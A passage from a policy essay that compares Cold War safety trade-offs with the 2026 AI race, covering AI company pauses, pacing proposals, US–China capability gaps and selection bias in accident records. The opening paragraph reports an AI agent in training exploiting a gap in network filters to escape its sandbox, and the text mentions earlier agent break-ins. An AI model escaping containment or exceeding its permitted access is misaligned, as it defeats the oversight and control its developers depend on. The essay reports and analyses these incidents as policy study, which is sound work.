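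A second pause followed a month later. On September 20 an agent in training used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot outside its sandbox. Qianlong.com reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a human reviewer received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped any use of them with tools. It resumed on October 1 but abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

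| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date at the time | The same |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models | 11 days | An agent got out of its sandbox |
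| November 30 | Anthropic | Start of training for its next models | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | To slow AI's improvement of itself |

The financial cost of OpenAI's pauses is not available. The company lost about 25 days of some of its most important training, plus whatever work it lost with the abandoned run and the jobs on hold. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that OpenAI sells to other businesses. The delay to Astra did not obviously drive customers away either. OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by early September, and demand was soon so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui,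 2026).

Not all of this lost time was the price of caution, since OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed.

Nobody is known to have publicly opposed either pause by arguing that a competitor or China would catch up. At a company meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. At the August briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He seems to have been citing other developers as a reason to improve safeguards rather than to hurry.

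The pauses show that a leading company can stop work for safety during a close race. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for long, or before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI also had a written rule covering Astra's case, which made it harder to continue as usual. Anthropic had withdrawn its own rule and later delayed a model anyway, so a company without such a commitment may still choose to wait, though it has made no promise that others can hold it to.

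### The 2026 dispute over pace

Staff at the AI companies had asked for help with this problem before OpenAI's first announcement. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, called on the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki both signed the letter.

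OpenAI supported the letter in similarly conditional terms, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Six weeks later, on September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

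In his September plan, Amodei treated commercial and national rivalry separately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the first step needs government help because some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. The plan also kept strict controls on exports to China so that American companies could slow down together without giving up the national lead.

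Amodei's November essay turned part of the plan into proposals for Congress, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

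Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition limits what one company will do alone, though Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and said the period might grow. The gap between American companies is usually about 60 to 90 days, so a leader that waited that long by itself could lose its place. If all of them had to wait, their order would stay roughly the same.

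China is a harder problem for the proposal. A company that produced two much stronger models a year would spend four to six months of that year waiting. It would lose less time than that, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Chinese companies would not have to wait unless their government agreed to similar limits. How much this matters depends on the American lead. In computing power, that lead is much larger than the gap between any two American companies.

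David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, rejected the proposal as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies wanted rules to protect them from smaller ones. He wrote that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that "big labs can absorb", but that they would not work for the many small, specialized models that businesses are now building. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models require.

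Sacks has a point about the threshold, since a rule meant for the frontier should not apply to models trained with 1 percent of the frontier's computing power, unless those models are dangerous in some other way. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and modify. But Congress could answer much of the objection by raising the threshold. The charge applies less well to the proposed wait, which would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

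His objection is about competition between American companies, not a race with China. In September he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to ask for nothing in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He preferred making companies liable for harm over requiring government approval. Liability gives a company a reason to spend on safety whatever its rivals do, but it works poorly for a disaster so large that the company could never pay for the damage.

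People outside the Trump administration were also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argued that the industry should not regulate itself even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, noted that Anthropic's stock rose about 8 percent in early trading when Amodei announced the delay and the proposals on November 30. One morning's prices prove little, and investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost the company almost nothing, or that new rules would hurt its competitors more, as Sacks alleged they would.

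The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but by early December Congress had passed no new law. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had by then come to believe that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had already advised safety-minded employees in an October essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice conflicts with the argument that a lead lets a company spend more on safety, because that argument depends on careful people working at the leading companies. If many of them followed his advice, the companies would lose safety staff they could not quickly replace, and the remaining employees might be less willing to call for a pause. Staying has drawbacks too, because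 safety researchers help make models reliable enough to sell and lend the company their reputation. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he went to Anthropic, so the industry kept his work, whereas Bengio was asking people to leave frontier companies altogether.

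## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the cases so far, people gave up some safety during a race, but hardly any decision-maker cited the rival as the reason.

| Case | Rival | What people gave up | Influence of the race | Result | What restored safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1943–1945 | Germany | Waste treatment, cooling time for fuel | Implied | Leaking tanks, iodine releases | Courts, states and Congress, from the 1980s |
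| Plutonium plants, 1947–1989 | Soviet Union | Waste disposal | Implied, weak | Contamination and a huge cleanup bill | The same |
| Older warheads, 1974–1990 | Soviet Union | Retrofits, taking a risky missile off alert | Implied | No known accident | Sandia's engineers, then Congress and the press |
| W88 warhead, 1983 | Soviet Union | Safer explosive | Implied, almost stated | No known accident | An outside panel, but only for loading |
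| Apollo 1, 1967 | Soviet Union | Earlier fire precautions | Implied, strong | Three deaths | The accident |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | United States | Another uncrewed test | Implied | One death | The accident |
| N1 Moon rocket, 1969–1972 | United States | Ground test of the first stage | Implied | Four failed launches | Nothing before cancellation |
| Fort Detrick, 1943–1969 | Germany and Japan, then the Soviet Union | Some protective cabinets | Implied | Infections, three postwar deaths | Its own safety staff |
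| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | United States | Possibly containment | Weak | At least 66 deaths | No known reform |
| Biodefense laboratories since 2001 | Terrorists and hostile states | Oversight | Implied, weak | Repeated accidents | Outside reviews, in part |
| K-19 submarine, 1961 | United States | Possibly emergency cooling | Disputed | At least eight deaths | Not known |
| Thresher and Scorpion, 1963–1968 | Soviet Union | Pipe tests, safety equipment | Weak for Thresher, strong for Scorpion | 228 deaths, causes uncertain | The sinkings |
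| Challenger, 1986 | Other launch providers | Safety staff | No evidence of a national race | Seven deaths | The accident |
| Artemis, 2025–2026 | China | No specific measure known | Implied at most | Safe crewed flight | NASA added a test flight |
| Pentagon testing, 2025–2026 | Unnamed adversaries | Independent testers | Implied at most | Weaker oversight | Congress, in part |
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 | Other AI companies | Promised chips, testing time | Implied for testing time | Harm unclear | Pauses after the 2026 break-ins |
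| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Other AI developers | A promise to stop training | Stated | No known cut in spending | Pledge not restored, but a later voluntary delay |

Anthropic's pledge is the only case of stated influence in the table. The Pentagon's AI strategy also cited a race as a reason to accept more risk, but no safety test is known to have ended because of it. However, AI companies may not rely on the race argument any more than Cold War officials did. The companies publish their safety frameworks and explain changes to reporters, while many memos in which a general or a Soviet minister might have made the argument are still secret.

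### Whether the rival was close

Fear of a German atomic bomb lasted longer than Germany's serious interest in building one. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, German officials had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt would probably fail, and they never built anything like the Manhattan Project's factories. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

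American officials had good evidence of this by November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured German documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. Hanford's first reactor had only just started up. The plant's shortest cooling times probably came in 1945, so competition with Germany is a poor explanation for the worst of the haste there, and the war with Japan is a better one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

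The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a larger mistake. In November 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, attributes the error to Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor intelligence and biased analysis.

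The agencies had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. In 1956 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, half as many as the Air Force had assumed. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and a month later they predicted 500 missiles instead. The journalist Fred Kaplan argues that analysts had kept their assumptions about Soviet aims and changed only the weapon.

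By June 1961 the agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union already had:

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| June | Air Force | At least 120 |
| June | State Department | 75–125 |
| June | Joint estimate | 50–100 |
| June | Army and Navy | "A few" |
| September | Air Force | About 50 |
| September | Joint estimate | 10–25 launchers |

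The September figures come from the intelligence estimate published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even the lower figure was probably too high. Daniel Ellsberg, then working on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, later said the Soviets had four missiles, compared with about 40 American ones.

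The military services' budget interests affected the estimates of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force could use a high estimate to argue for a bigger share of the defense budget, while the Army and Navy, which competed for the same money, had reason to prefer a low one. Satellite photographs eventually settled the question. The first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. But the mistake took almost four years to correct, and the United States did not slow its missile program afterward. The missile gap shows how badly a government can misjudge a rival while preparing for war, though it is not known to have caused a particular cut in safety.

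Governments have also underestimated their rivals. According to the historian Houghton, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American national security experts had expected. Both sides misjudged each other's biological weapons programs. Soviet leaders expanded theirs partly because they thought the United States had secretly kept its own, while Western governments did not learn the scale of the Soviet program until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In the Moon race, how close the Soviet Union was depended on the goal. In 1969 it was at least two years from a landing, but a few months earlier it had been weeks from sending cosmonauts around the Moon.

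An estimate made without direct evidence can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the people who make it may benefit from the error. Still, the record doesn't support a rule that rivals are always further behind than officials claim.

### How close China is in AI

Estimates of China's progress in AI rest on better evidence than the missile forecasts did, because anyone can test a released model and commercial satellites can photograph a data center. These estimates put China months behind in models but much further behind in computing power.

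*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November. Raschka counted only publicly available models, so the American lead could be longer if companies are keeping better models private.

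Other estimates of the lead are longer. Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs are six to nine months ahead. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on tests of hacking ability.

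The gap in computing power is much wider. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much as China, and Parrack says nine. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI reached that figure. Epoch used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power four buildings could supply to computers, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Three of the buildings were already running, with computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Horinger is only one site,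 but the researchers found just two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

The gap in chip production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. This ratio exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Nvidia sells chips around the world and Chinese companies use foreign chips as well as Huawei's.

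More computing power also doesn't speed up research in proportion, because researchers can't do everything in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable.

The claim that the rival is close is therefore much better supported for AI models than it was for Soviet missiles in 1961. By Raschka's measure, a single 60-to-90-day wait, like the one Amodei wants the law to require, could erase most or all of the American lead if Chinese companies kept their current pace.

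Chinese developers might not keep their pace if American companies slowed down, because some of their progress depends on American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, the forum writers tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be after such a slowdown. They note that Chinese developers benefit from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States would lose less of its lead than the simple calculation suggests. It would probably still lose some, because Chinese developers could catch up using their own researchers, data and chips.

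The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a similar position in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). It adds that if Washington considers slowing down, it must seriously try to secure Chinese restraint in return.

### What brought safety money back

Visible accidents usually produced the quickest response.

| What prompted the change | What changed | How long it took |
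|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | The Navy created SUBSAFE after Thresher sank | Less than two months |
| Fatal accident | NASA flew a crew in the redesigned Apollo capsule | 21 months |
| Engineers' warnings | The government began modifying older warheads | About 10 years from Fowler's 1974 letter |
| Congress and the press | The Air Force took the SRAM-A missile off alert | 16 years from the first warnings |
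| Courts, states and Congress | The weapons plants received more money for environmental work | About 40 years from the 1948 warning |

The comparison makes responses to accidents look faster than they were, because it times them from the deaths and the other cases from the first warning. A medical researcher warned NASA about fire in pure oxygen in 1964, so Apollo's response took about four years when measured from the first warning, which is still faster than the response to the warheads or the waste.

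An accident can have this effect only if people outside the program learn about it. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and the anthrax program soon continued elsewhere. At Hanford, leaking tanks led to no comparable reform for decades. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its agents' break-ins in July 2026 and announced a pause within a month. The response to an accident can also fade. NASA lost most of its safety staff in the years after Apollo, and success made people in the submarine program complacent.

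Outside reviews had mixed results. Officials ignored or dismissed the advisers who criticized nuclear waste disposal in 1948 and the 1960s. GAO has warned about biodefense laboratories since 2007, but the government has not put one body in charge of them. The Drell panel did better because it reported to Congress in public, when lawmakers and newspapers were already concerned about warheads. Its work led to a safer way of loading Trident missiles, but the government did not adopt a safer explosive for them.

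Courts had more power because they could order an agency to obey the law. A judge ruled against the Energy Department in 1984, and its environmental spending at the weapons plants rose quickly later in the decade, though the ruling was only one of several pressures.

The end of a rivalry was the least reliable remedy. Better relations with the Soviet Union in the early 1970s did not bring more money for nuclear waste, and spending on it rose before the Cold War ended. The SRAM-A missile came off alert soon after the Berlin Wall fell, but Congress and the press were also calling for its removal. After the Moon race, NASA's safety staff shrank faster than the rest of the agency. The end of a race reduces the pressure to hurry, but it can also remove the reason to fund the program and its safety staff.

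### Whether the history applies to AI

The AI race differs from the Cold War programs in who pays for safety, how well engineers understand it and how quickly the technology changes.

Private companies do most of the spending on frontier AI. During the Cold War, Congress could fund a warhead retrofit or refuse to, and taxpayers covered the cost. An AI company that delays a model bears most of the cost itself, and its closest rival may be another American company. Congress can require tests, but there is no safety budget for it to restore. Contractors such as Du Pont, Rockwell and Thiokol also had financial reasons to put production first, which makes the difference smaller.

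AI safety is also less settled than warhead engineering. By 1972 Sandia had a system that met the Pentagon's standard for accidental detonation, so the remaining question was when to install it. Nobody has a reliable way to keep an advanced AI model under control, so there is no finished solution to buy. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear waste in 1948, when experts disagreed about the danger and had no proven method of final disposal. AI developers need time for research more than the warhead designers did, so the warhead cases may understate its value.

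AI development is also faster. A ten-year delay like the one before the warhead modifications would span many generations of models, and a two-year outside review could cover systems that were no longer in use by the time it finished. But a company can withdraw or update a model much faster than the Air Force could rebuild a missile. Anthropic took two models out of service in June 2026 and brought them back within three weeks.

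Haydn Belfield, who studied catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, thinks the history is instructive despite such differences. In 2022 he compared the Manhattan Project with the American missile buildup and argued that sincere, brilliant people joined both because they believed they were in a desperate race with a tyranny. In both cases the rival had not launched the crash program these people feared. He thinks their work may have brought the atomic bomb forward by about a decade and large missile forces by about five years.

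Belfield worries that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China. His own community reminded him of RAND in the late 1950s, where analysts worked 70-hour weeks and some declined a generous pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect it. He advises researchers to confirm that a rival is racing, to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that a crash program can't succeed without expert support.

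Belfield's dates are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and his examples concern whether to race, not how much to spend on safety. A reader objected that a few cases can't establish a general pattern. Belfield agreed and said he meant them as a cautionary tale. He also thinks that joining the Manhattan Project in its early years was defensible given what people knew. His advice is better supported than any claim that races are usually imaginary, since the Soviet bomb and biological program were both real.

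The comparison with the Cold War can also mislead if China and the United States have different goals. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He said they wanted to use AI and were developing everything from chips to applications. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a discussion that included Chan, examined why the two countries have chosen different strategies.

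If Chan is right, a contest to build a superhuman model first has no close Cold War parallel, because both superpowers wanted bombs, missiles and a Moon landing. But a government's goals can change, as the Soviet Union's did when it committed to a Moon landing three years after Kennedy did. Chinese companies might also pursue general intelligence even if officials don't make it a national goal. Wang thinks the race is real and the American lead is only months. The disagreement matters because China's current models show what its companies can do, but no one can tell from them how its government would act if American companies slowed down.

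### Accidents leave better records

The cases in the table are not a fair sample of programs that raced. Apollo 1 and Challenger led to public inquiries that preserved memos and testimony. A rushed program that caused no harm would probably have had no inquiry, and much of the evidence of its haste would have disappeared.

Studying only accidents can make racing look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 90 of 100 hazardous programs are racing a rival, and that every program has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident whether it races or not. About nine of the ten expected accidents would then happen in racing programs, even though the race had no effect. A historian who looked only at the accidents would find a rival in nearly every case and might wrongly blame the race.

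Investigators may also be more likely to notice schedule pressure after a failure. The Orion heat shield worked in April 2026, so NASA's decision to keep it now looks like sound engineering. If the shield had failed, the same decision would probably have become a famous example of haste. The old warheads are a rare case in which a dispute was recorded in detail even though no disaster occurred, largely because Stevens, who had worked on their safety, wrote a history of it.

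Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The Soviet submarine fleet may have had reactor accidents that nobody outside it has heard of. Closed archives could also contain explicit statements that rivals influenced decisions, where the open record only implies it.

Comparisons that include uneventful years are less vulnerable to these problems. Two examples are Ølgaard's accident rates for naval reactors and the Navy's submarine losses before and after SUBSAFE. Secrecy and better technology may explain part of both results, but neither result depends on a few famous disasters. No similar count exists for AI, because companies don't report how many hours their agents run or how many serious failures they have.
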